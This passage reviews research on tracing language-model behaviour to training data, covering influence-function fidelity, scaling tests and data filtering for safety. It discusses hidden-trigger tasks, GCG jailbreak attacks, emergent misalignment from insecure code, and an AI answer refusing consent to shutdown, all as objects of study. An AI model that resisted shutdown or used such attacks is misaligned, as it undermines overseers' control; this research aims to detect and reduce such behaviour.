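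In long training runs, the gradient can also grow too large for the computer to represent. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million parameters. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over the whole run, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, but the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the gradient on the way back kept the scores finite but did not make them useful. The LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from zero with only 12 retrained models each.

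The scores matched the effect of retraining closely over short stretches of the same kind of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained it for 100 more steps and scored only the data from those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of these four windows and 0.86 in the other. With the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they lengthened the window to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so the length may not be the only cause. For comparison, one pass through 41,797 conversations in batches of 64 takes about 650 steps.

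Lee and colleagues also tested the plain gradient dot product at a single checkpoint, using the same removals. Across six windows, its LDS was near zero, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. This is strong evidence against using a plain dot product to predict the effect of retraining, even over a short stretch. It is weaker evidence about whether the dot product can rank the training examples most responsible for a behaviour at the top, because random removals barely test this. The result also doesn't show how well cosine similarity or LESS would have performed.

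### Loss and behaviour

All of these correlations concern the loss on a fixed text. A developer cares whether the model complies with a dangerous request, and the size of a change in loss doesn't determine whether compliance changes. Suppose a model always picks its most probable first word, and an answer that begins with "Sure" leads to compliance. If removing a conversation from the training data lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.90 to 0.60, the loss on that word rises by 0.41 and the model still complies. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "I" becomes the most probable first word, the loss rises by only 0.04 and the model refuses.

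The table shows measurements from the arithmetic models for the four windows with 152 million parameters. The test used 200 problems of a kind that was not in the training data.

| Problems solved before the window | Typical loss on the correct answers | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.342 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.101 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.0067 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.00055 | 0.99 |

In the first window, the scores predicted changes in loss almost perfectly, even though the model could not solve any problems. The loss then fell by 70% before the model could solve more than 17 problems. The wording of the target also matters. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic-trained models solved up to 99% of one set of problems when these were written in a format close to the training data, but at most 2% when they were written in ordinary English. A score for one phrasing of a dangerous request may therefore be of little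 use for another.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that this gap between parameters and behaviour is the most basic reason influence functions fail. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared four ways of ranking the training data. One was the plain gradient dot product. Two added a curvature correction, one using LiSSA and the other using DataInf, which averages the inverses of many small matrices instead of inverting their average. The fourth used no gradients and compared the final layer's hidden states at the last token.

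The experiments used three kinds of task. In the first, the training data contained 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests and 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples. In the second, the correct training examples were those of the same class as the target, such as the same emotion, the same rule for altering a sentence or the same type of arithmetic problem. In the third, they were those with the same hidden trigger phrase as the target. The table gives the percentage of targets for Llama-2-7B whose top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

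| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful, 20 of 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Five emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Ten sentence rules | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Ten arithmetic types | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
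| Five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The results for Mistral-7B were similar. For one target, an answer about how to commit insider trading, the dot product and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Ranking by hidden states put instructions for stealing someone's identity first.

Most of these poor results measure whether a method finds the examples expected to be influential, not whether its scores match the effect of retraining. Li and colleagues decided in advance which examples should be influential and did not check by removing them one at a time. They did retrain on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence rules, the examples selected using hidden states produced better models than those selected using gradients, so the low accuracy there is probably not due only to wrong assumptions about which examples are influential. For arithmetic,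 every method's selection worked about as well as the full dataset.

The set-up also put gradients at a disadvantage. Ranking the 250 examples at random would put a harmful one first 8% of the time, but ranking them by the dot product of their gradients with the target's did so only 0.1% of the time. Noise alone would not explain a result so far below chance. A few harmless examples probably had very long gradients and came first for nearly every target, which cosine similarity would have prevented. Training on the mixed data could also last up to 50 passes, by which time the model may predict the harmful answers so well that their gradients almost vanish. Ranking by hidden states put a harmful example first for nearly every target, but the top 20 contained only about half of the 20 harmful examples with Llama-2-7B and 16% with Mistral-7B.

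One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give for the failures is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that with LoRA the Hessian has few directions with any curvature, so the damped inverse (*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹ is close to *I*/λ and the correction does nothing. This argument only works if the damping is larger than the curvature. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 4, the damped inverse along that direction is 0.24, not 1/λ = 10, and the gradients of training examples tend to lie along such directions. LiSSA does give nearly the same results as the dot product in the table, but Li and colleagues ran it for ten iterations when it often needs thousands, which may have been too few for the correction to take effect.

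Another explanation is that there is no clear way to tell when fine-tuning has converged. As training went on, the accuracy of the dot product and DataInf rose and fell together, while hidden states stayed reliable. This is a fair objection to influence functions, which assume that training has finished at a minimum of the loss. It does not apply to trajectory methods, which follow the steps that training took and need neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. These methods also point to a mismatch between the formula and the optimiser, a cause that Li and colleagues did not examine.

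The remaining explanation is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless examples changed its attack success rate by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful ones raised it by 90.71. Distance is therefore uninformative, but no influence score relies on distance alone, because the direction of the move also affects the loss. With a target gradient of (3, 1), for example, moving the parameters by (−0.1, 0) lowers the loss by 0.3, while a move of the same length at right angles to the gradient leaves it almost unchanged. There is still a gap between loss and behaviour, and the 2026 work does not close it, since Deng and colleagues and the MAGIC team check the accuracy of their scores only against changes in loss.

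### Randomness between training runs

Fidelity tests compare the scores with retraining as if retraining gave one true answer, although the result varies from run to run. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

No attribution method can reduce the variance between training runs, because that variance does not depend on the data. The variation between runs can easily be larger than the effect of removing a single example. Suppose removing one conversation raises the loss on a harmful answer by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.014, and estimating the effect with a standard error of half its size takes about 800 pairs of runs.

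Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of leave-one-out as a standard. Experimenters can reduce it by using the same seed for both runs in a pair. Li and colleagues did this in their leave-one-out test of LoRIF, and also switched off every other source of randomness they could. In an experiment without these controls, a low correlation could come from noise in the measurements rather than from inaccurate scores.

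MAGIC and trajectory-specific leave-one-out avoid the problem by fixing every random choice. Both concern how one particular run would have gone with different data. This suits a developer who wants to explain an existing model's answer, but is less useful to one who plans to filter the data and train again with a new seed. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A ranking that is almost perfect for one run can therefore be nearly useless for another. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would predict the effect on a typical run, but would take several times as much compute.

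Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among the highest and lowest scores. In one comparison, their share of these scores was 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. A developer might therefore trust a finding that one source supplies many of the top-ranked conversations more than the rank of any single conversation.

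### Effects of groups

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that scores add up across examples because of the first-order approximation. The effects of retraining need not add up, and even small interactions between examples can matter a great deal because a large group contains so many pairs. Suppose removing any one of 97 unsafe conversations raises the loss on a harmful answer by 0.001, and removing any two together adds a further 0.0001. The scores would predict a rise of 0.097 for the whole group, but its 4,656 pairs would add another 0.466.

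The worked examples in the arithmetic data show that adding up scores can be a misleading way to predict the effect of deleting a whole group. Their scores averaged close to zero because the many helpful and many harmful blocks roughly cancelled out. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. This is not a strict test of additivity, because the scores and the deletion came from different stretches of training. But the worked examples were the only ones written in the format of the test, so the model could do without any one block as long as the others remained.

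## What has been checked on the largest models and datasets

The largest model in the leave-one-out tests described so far was OLMo-3-7B, and it was trained on only 512 short sequences. Researchers have computed influence scores at much larger scales, for a model with 70 billion parameters and for every document in a pretraining set of 160 billion tokens. Completing such a run shows that the method is feasible at that size, and reading the highest-ranked documents shows whether they look sensible. Neither shows that the scores are accurate, because a plain word search would also return sensible-looking documents.

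Two alternative methods avoid computing a gradient for every training example. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from changes in a model's activations. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces DABGO, which briefly trains the model on the output to be explained. The table compares these methods with the gradient methods that researchers have run at the largest sizes.

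| Work | Largest model | Data scored | Check at that size | Check against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences | Reading the top results | None (PBRF only, up to 810 million) |
| Choe and colleagues, LoGra | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | Reading the top results | Small image models and GPT-2 |
| Chang and colleagues, TrackStar | 8 billion | 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) | Labelled facts, one more training step | None |
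| Li and colleagues, LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | One more training step, ratings by another model | GPT-2 small (124 million) |
| Kreer and colleagues, Bayesian influence functions | About 3 billion | 50 million tokens | These are the method's stated limits | Up to 14 million |
| Dagli and colleagues, STRIDE | 1.38 billion in the main tests, 32 billion in an illustration | Up to 11.4 million examples | Reading one answer at 32 billion | Models in the main tests |
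| Berdoz and colleagues, DABGO | GPT-2-style | 230 million tokens | One more training step | Four outputs, with 2 million tokens of training data |

None of the checks against retraining in the table used a model with more than 1.38 billion parameters. Detection tests take less compute and have been run on larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter model in the RepT experiments.

### Searching the training data of a 52-billion-parameter model

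Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The outputs they studied ranged from simple facts to an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down.

EK-FAC made the curvature correction practical to compute, but the method still needed a gradient for every candidate sequence. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining set would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, and each new target would have required computing them again.

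One solution was to shortlist candidates with TF-IDF, a search formula that rewards shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Their version simplifies to

score of a document = Σ log((*C* + 1) / (*n*(*t*) + 0.5)), over the target's tokens *t* that appear in it

where *C* is the number of documents and *n*(*t*) is the number that contain token *t*. In a collection of 10 million documents, a shared token that appears in half of them adds 0.7 to the score, while one that appears in only 100 adds 11.5. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each target and computed influence only for those.

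A sequence outside the shortlist cannot appear in the results, however much it influenced the model. The shortlist would therefore miss a conversation that encourages compliance but shares no words with the harmful answer. It may also make the results look better than they are, because all 10,000 candidates share words with the target and even a random choice among them could look relevant. If two targets produce different lists, the difference may come from the word search rather than from the model.

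Grosse and colleagues therefore also searched unfiltered data. They compressed the targets' curvature-corrected gradients to rank 32, which hardly changed the scores and let them keep hundreds of these gradients in memory. They could then compute each training gradient once and compare it with all the targets. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

To judge whether they had searched enough sequences, Grosse and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest 0.01% of scores from a scan of 5 million. For most targets, they estimated that 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the top ten from the shortlist. They acknowledge, however, that they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found. The scores followed a power law, in which extremely high values are rare but not negligible. If the curve for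 the shutdown answer continued, searching ten times as much text would typically find a top score about six times as high.

Influence was also spread over many sequences. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the target. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight plotted targets. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Deleting a handful of top-ranked sequences should therefore have little effect.

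### More abstract influences in larger models

The most influential training text was less literally related to the target in larger models. For the shutdown answer, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short strings with the target, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave behind a computer called Hal. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert.

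Other targets showed the same pattern. For a word problem about someone selling clips, the smallest model's top sequence was a legal document about clips on a lift, and the largest model's was an explanation of how to calculate an average. Simple facts were an exception. For a sentence about how economists measure inflation, both models' top sequences mentioned the Consumer Price Index.

Influence between languages also grew with model size. Anthropic reports that researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, and that the ten English sequences most influential for the original had much more influence on the translations in the larger models. However, a sequence had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero.

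These results are suggestive, but they depend on people reading the top sequences. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and usually showed the next sequence in the ranking instead. They did not know whether these sequences were errors or real influences. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the raw rankings.

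Of the four language models, Grosse and colleagues numerically checked only the smallest against the PBRF, using 500 training examples in each check. Even for that model, they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimisation steps. They also changed the curvature estimate for the largest models, using a coarser approximation within each layer to save memory. The evidence for a move from shared words to shared themes therefore comes from comparing one model that had a numerical check with three that did not.

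### TrackStar and a whole pretraining set

TrackStar needs no shortlist. Chang and colleagues used it to score all 365 million passages of C4, the English web text on which they had pretrained their 8-billion-parameter model. It works as follows:

1. Add up the loss gradients of a passage's tokens, or of the answer's tokens for a target.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser records during training.
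3. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Shrink directions that many gradients share, using a matrix *R*.
5. Scale the result to length 1, and take the dot product of passage and target.

For the fourth step, they mix two curvature estimates:

*R* = λ *R*_targets + (1 − λ) *R*_training

One estimate comes from the target questions and the other from the training data. For the C4 search, the target estimate has a weight of λ = 0.99. Because the questions use fixed templates, their gradients share directions that reflect the wording rather than the fact, and the high weight on the target estimate removes most of that similarity. The stored gradients took up 87 TB.

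The table shows the results for 5,415 facts. Gecko is a model that compares the meanings of texts. The dot product and cosine both include the adjustment in step 2. The last column is the tail-patch score, which is how many percentage points the answer's probability rose, on average, after one more training step on one of the top ten passages.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Increase in probability |
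|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

As in the smaller Wikipedia search, the passages that most affected the model's prediction of a fact often did not state that fact. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's, although BM25 was far better at finding passages that state the fact.

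The labels for whether a passage supports a fact are less reliable here because another model produced them. In a manual check, 13% of the passages labelled as supporting a fact did not support it, and 11% of those labelled as not supporting it did. These error rates are too low to explain the gap between BM25 and TrackStar.

The passages suggest why the two kinds of document differ. For facts that appear 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the passages in TrackStar's top ten stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names involved. Some passages in this second group could support a guess. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. But for a question about the city where an Ethiopian man had died, the top passage was about an American professor with the same first name.

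Other results looked like noise. A podcast listing ranked first for the city where Cadillac was formed. One passage that ranked highly for the answer "English" was mostly a repeated notice that a web page was available in English. Chang and colleagues suggest that repetition lets many weak similarities add up to a high score.

TrackStar also found passages that supported the model's answer for 28.5% of the 1,592 questions the model got wrong. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key listed him as a comedian.

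### LoGra and LoRIF on large models

Choe and colleagues used retraining to test LoGra only on small models. They measured its LDS, and they also retrained without the examples it ranked highest, using several random seeds. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they instead read the top-ranked text and found that it generally resembled the model's output. Chang and colleagues provide a better check at this size, because one version of TrackStar in their Wikipedia search is essentially LoGra. One training step on a sentence this version retrieved raised the probability of the answer by 0.85 percentage points, almost as much as the full TrackStar's 0.90.

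Li and colleagues used a similar test for LoRIF. They sampled 1,000 questions, let each model answer them, and searched the model's fine-tuning data for the sources of each answer. The table shows how much one training step on the top-ranked examples raised the answer's probability.

| Model | Method | Increase (percentage points) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Hidden states | 0.14 | 17 GiB |
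| | Dot product | 0.41 | 1,639 GiB |
| | LoGra | 0.55 | 1,639 GiB |
| | LoRIF, same projection | 0.50 | 81 GiB |
| | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.99 | 647 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.18 | 1,815 GiB |
| | LoRIF, smaller projection | 0.26 | 334 GiB |
| | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.39 | 1,335 GiB |

Larger projections helped on both models, so keeping more of each gradient still helps at 70 billion parameters. The smaller increases for Apertus don't show that the methods are less accurate on it, because Li and colleagues trained on the top eight examples together for OLMo but the top 48 for Apertus, and chose each model's learning rate by hand. The table also has no row for random fine-tuning examples, so some of each increase could come from practice at answering in the right format.

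They justify the one-step test by comparing it with the LDS on GPT-2 small, where methods that did well on one usually did well on the other, except for hidden-state similarity. This supports using the test instead of retraining to compare gradient methods, but only at 124 million parameters. In their leave-one-out experiment with 1,024 examples, the average correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra, so even on this small model the predicted rankings matched the measured ones only moderately.

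Li and colleagues also asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to rate the top example for each answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). LoRIF averaged 3.04 on OLMo and 2.91 on Apertus, compared with 2.49 and 2.24 for LoGra. Higher ratings are useful to a developer who wants relevant examples to read. But BM25 also optimises relevance, and on C4 the most relevant passages were not the ones that most affected the model.

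### STRIDE and DABGO

STRIDE treats attribution as a puzzle with many unknowns and few measurements. Dagli and colleagues assign training examples to up to 1,000 overlapping random subsets. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment to the model's activations that makes it better at predicting the examples in the subset, with little effect on others. They then apply each adjustment to the target and record how much its loss falls. If an influential example belongs to subsets 3, 17 and 40, those three measurements should stand out. To find the individual scores *w*, they minimise

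½ ‖*y* − *Mw*‖² + λ ‖*w*‖₁

where *y* contains the measurements and *M* records which examples belong to which subsets. The last term is the sum of the scores' absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to zero.

STRIDE works only if few training examples are influential. If 50 of 11.4 million examples are influential, it needs on the order of 617 measurements, which is within the 1,000 available. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of their data. But in Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for at most about half of the positive influence, and 1% of 11.4 million is 114,000 examples. If influence is as spread out in other large models, STRIDE would have too few measurements to recover most of it.

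On pretraining data, STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods tested and ran over 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives. These results are promising for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE's adjustments don't come from retrained models, so the case for it depends on such tests. Part of its training objective also encourages the effects of examples to add up, as the LDS assumes they do. For larger models, Dagli and colleagues give illustrations. In one, STRIDE traced a flawed proof by OLMo-2-7B that √2 is irrational to proofs about √3 and the cube root of 3.

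DABGO is closer to gradient similarity than it looks. Berdoz and colleagues make two copies of the model. They train one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely, and then rank training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. If *F* is an estimate of curvature and *c* sets the size of a small step, the parameters of the copies are θ − *c F*⁻¹ g(*q*) and θ + *c F*⁻¹ g(*q*). The difference in loss on a training example *z* is therefore about

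2*c* |g(*z*) · *F*⁻¹ g(*q*)|

This is the absolute value of an influence function score. DABGO gets it by running each training example through both copies, without computing the example's gradient. But it has to repeat these runs for every new target, whereas stored gradients can be reused.

Berdoz and colleagues also used a one-step test, but they measured how much the output's probability changed in either direction. With the top ten examples from Wikipedia, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for both TrackStar and a random choice. TrackStar did poorly here despite its success on the 8-billion-parameter model. They left out its correction for the target questions, which may explain part of the difference. Their measure also suits DABGO, which ranks examples by the absolute size of their effect.

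DABGO was compared with other methods on four outputs from a model trained on books. For each output, the top 20, 50 or 100 examples chosen by each method were removed and the model was retrained from scratch. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the outputs more than removing the other methods' choices did. Four outputs are too few to establish that DABGO is generally better. Training examples overlapped by half, so all the text of a removed example could remain in its neighbours.

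### Separating model size from dataset size

Large models are usually trained on more data, for longer and in more stages than small ones. Each of these could affect the scores differently. The table shows the direction of the evidence for each, with fidelity shown separately from the detection of documents that state a fact.

| What grows | Fidelity | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Falling in one small test | Improving |
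| Competing examples | Untested separately | Falling without normalisation, roughly holding with it |
| Duplicates | Untested separately | Falling |
| Length of training | Falling | Improving |
| Training stages | Unknown | Unknown |

In the leave-one-out test of dattri-LLM, full-size EK-FAC matched the results of retraining less closely on the two larger models than on GPT-2, but each model had only one training run. In Chang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, TrackStar got better at finding passages that state a fact as the model grew from 154 million parameters to 1 billion and then 8 billion. Compressing gradients may also hurt results more in larger models. TrackStar's results began to level off at 65,536 numbers per gradient for the two smaller models but were still improving for the largest.

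**Competing examples.** A score can be equally accurate on a small and a large dataset and still produce a much worse list on the large one. If one irrelevant sentence in 300 outranks the right one, the right one comes second among 300 irrelevant sentences but about 65,000th among 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 for TRAK with 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They attribute most of the failure to TRAK's choice of loss and its lack of normalisation. The small test used the same loss, also without normalisation, but the problem did not show up there.

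The cosine's performance fell less with the larger dataset. The share of facts with a supporting result in its top ten was 41% in the Wikipedia search and 39% in the C4 search, which had 19 times as many candidates. However, BM25's share rose from 77% to 85%, which suggests that C4 had more supporting passages to find. The cosine's ability to find them may therefore have declined more than the two-point drop indicates.

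Duplicate training examples lowered recall for the invented functions, although the log-odds correction largely fixed this. The same problem may also occur in C4. For facts that appeared at least 10,000 times, fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact or mentioned the names in it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training. Some of the questions were also faulty, such as one asking which country "City" is in.

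Scores that follow the training run became less accurate on longer runs, and MAGIC failed over a full run. But as pretraining went on, TrackStar found more passages that state a fact. These results are compatible because a model could come to depend more on plain statements of a fact while the effect of deleting any one of them became harder to predict.

**Training stages.** A developer may want to know which pretraining documents led to an answer from a fine-tuned assistant. Deleting a document changes the pretrained model, and fine-tuning then starts from different parameters. An estimate has to follow the change through both stages:

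influence = g(*q*) · *J* *H*⁻¹ g(*z*)

Here *H*⁻¹ g(*z*) is the shift in the pretrained parameters, up to a constant factor, and *J* describes how fine-tuning changes that shift. In the two-parameter example, B's shift is (0.5, −4) and its score without fine-tuning is −2.5. If fine-tuning keeps the first component of the shift but removes three-quarters of the second, the score becomes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and B changes from harmful to helpful.

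Grosse and colleagues scored only pretrained models, so their results concern why an answer was available to the assistant, not why fine-tuning made the assistant choose it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use EK-FAC to address this problem for models in which fine-tuning changes every parameter (*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*). They report experiments that support the method, along with case studies on dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters. Case studies on one model cannot show how accuracy changes as developers add more training stages, such as reinforcement learning after instruction tuning.

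### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Gradients take much less compute to calculate on a small model, so a developer might use them to rank the training data of a large one. Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter model this way to filter data for larger models. Choosing useful data is easier than tracing a particular answer to its training examples, because many different selections can work equally well.

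The evidence for using a small model to trace a larger one's behaviour is mostly discouraging. In Grosse and colleagues' examples, an 810-million-parameter stand-in would have returned text about bishops for the shutdown answer and missed much of the influence between languages. It would have done better on simple facts, because the top 100 sequences often contained the relevant information at every model size. Many of their target answers came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models they analysed, and they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to it.

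Small and large models would rank training examples somewhat differently even if size made no difference. In the arithmetic experiments, rankings from separate runs of small models were almost uncorrelated, although the kinds of data ranked highest and lowest were more stable. A small model used in place of a large one may therefore be more useful for choosing which data source to inspect than for picking individual conversations.

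Researchers also use small models as stand-ins, testing a method on GPT-2 and then using it on a model hundreds of times larger. Rank-one storage causes similar losses in GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, which suggests that the compression carries over to a larger model, but not that the influence estimates do.

A developer could test whether a smaller model can stand in for a larger one by using fine-tuning data, where retraining is practical. They would rank the same conversations with a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, remove each model's top 100 in turn, and retrain the larger model several times. If both removals reduced the harmful behaviour equally, the smaller model's ranking would be good enough for that behaviour, even if the two lists had few conversations in common.

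## Whether filtering by score changes the model's behaviour

Pan and colleagues reduced unsafe answers by filtering out unsafe conversations, but they had planted those conversations themselves. Most developers face behaviours that nobody planted, and the studies closest to that situation, all from 2026, have conflicting results.

Reddy and colleagues made several models harder to attack by removing a fifth of a popular fine-tuning dataset. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, more than halved a harmful behaviour that a model had learned from preference data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trained a model on 5% of a conversation dataset, and it was as capable as a model trained on the full dataset and less harmful.

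Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) that removing high-scoring examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues got a similar result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) when they deleted influential examples or gave them extra weight.

| Work | Model | Data scored | Share removed | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
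| Reddy and colleagues | Four models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 939,343 instruction examples | 20% | Random removal | Attack success 3 to 15 points lower than the control |
| Xiao and Aranguri | OLMo 2 7B | 378,341 preference pairs | 0.8% to 7.9% | Random removal | Harmful responses at 3% to 6%, control at 7% to 8% |
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | OpenAssistant conversations | 95% | Training on everything | Equal capability, fewer harmful answers |
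| Rosser and Lee | OLMo 3 7B | 25,000 reasoning examples | 10% and 25% | Random removal | Little or no benefit, except for refusal |
| Luo and colleagues | Four models, 1 to 7 billion parameters | 64,000 instruction examples | 2.5% | Random removal | No reliable benefit from deletion |

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, filtered Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and responses. Their targets were 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, SafeRLHF, which they grouped by gradient similarity. They used SimpleLoRIF to score each training example against its nearest group, then removed the 20% with the highest scores. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

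They fine-tuned each model three times and attacked it with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated method that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string to make the model more likely to comply. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language model judge | SafeTulu |
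|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction of up to 22%, from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. Compared with random removal, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 15.0 percentage points for Qwen but only 2.7 for the largest model, which was already hard to attack. On a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, the improvement was about 3 to 6 points. General ability hardly changed.

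The comparison with the judge is less fair than it looks. The judge rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, and ties at the cut-off were broken at random. This filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven collections of maths, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the judge detects only surface content, but random choice among examples rated 0 would also produce them. If that is the cause, the judge rated only about 5% of the data above 0, and the other removed examples were chosen at random. When each method removed 5%, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B was 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with gradients, a difference well within the error.

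Removing more data eventually made the model less safe. With gradient filtering, the success rate for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, but it rose back to 39.0% when the share reached 40%. The filter may have started to remove too many useful refusals. Even at 20%, it removed about two-fifths of each of Tulu 3's two main safety collections, and one of the removed examples that Reddy and colleagues print is a plain refusal. Gradient methods also had trouble in *DATE-LM* with safe examples that resemble unsafe ones.

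Other removed examples had no obvious connection to safety. In one maths collection, Python error messages were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among the rest. In two multilingual collections, the filter removed English examples more often than examples in other languages. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's clean data may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the targets are also in English. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns don't show which features make a model less safe, and propose a test that removes only the examples with Python errors and retrains the model.

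### What an AUC of 0.865 means for rare culprits

Before filtering Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link harmful answers to training data on a different subject. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both fine-tuned on insecure code by other researchers. The targets were each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

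They then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The ROC-AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The same models before fine-tuning gave 0.552 and 0.431.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between the code and the harmful answers appears only after a model has become misaligned. However, the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, so part of the separation between the two sets could come from the models' familiarity with the insecure code. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help to rule this out.

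A second control, in which each fine-tuned model scored the code against the other model's harmful answers, also complicates the result. The AUC was still 0.832 when Mistral used Qwen's answers, but it fell to 0.247 when Qwen used Mistral's, which means the secure code usually scored higher. A missing signal would give an AUC near 0.5, so some other property of the text must have pushed the ranking the wrong way.

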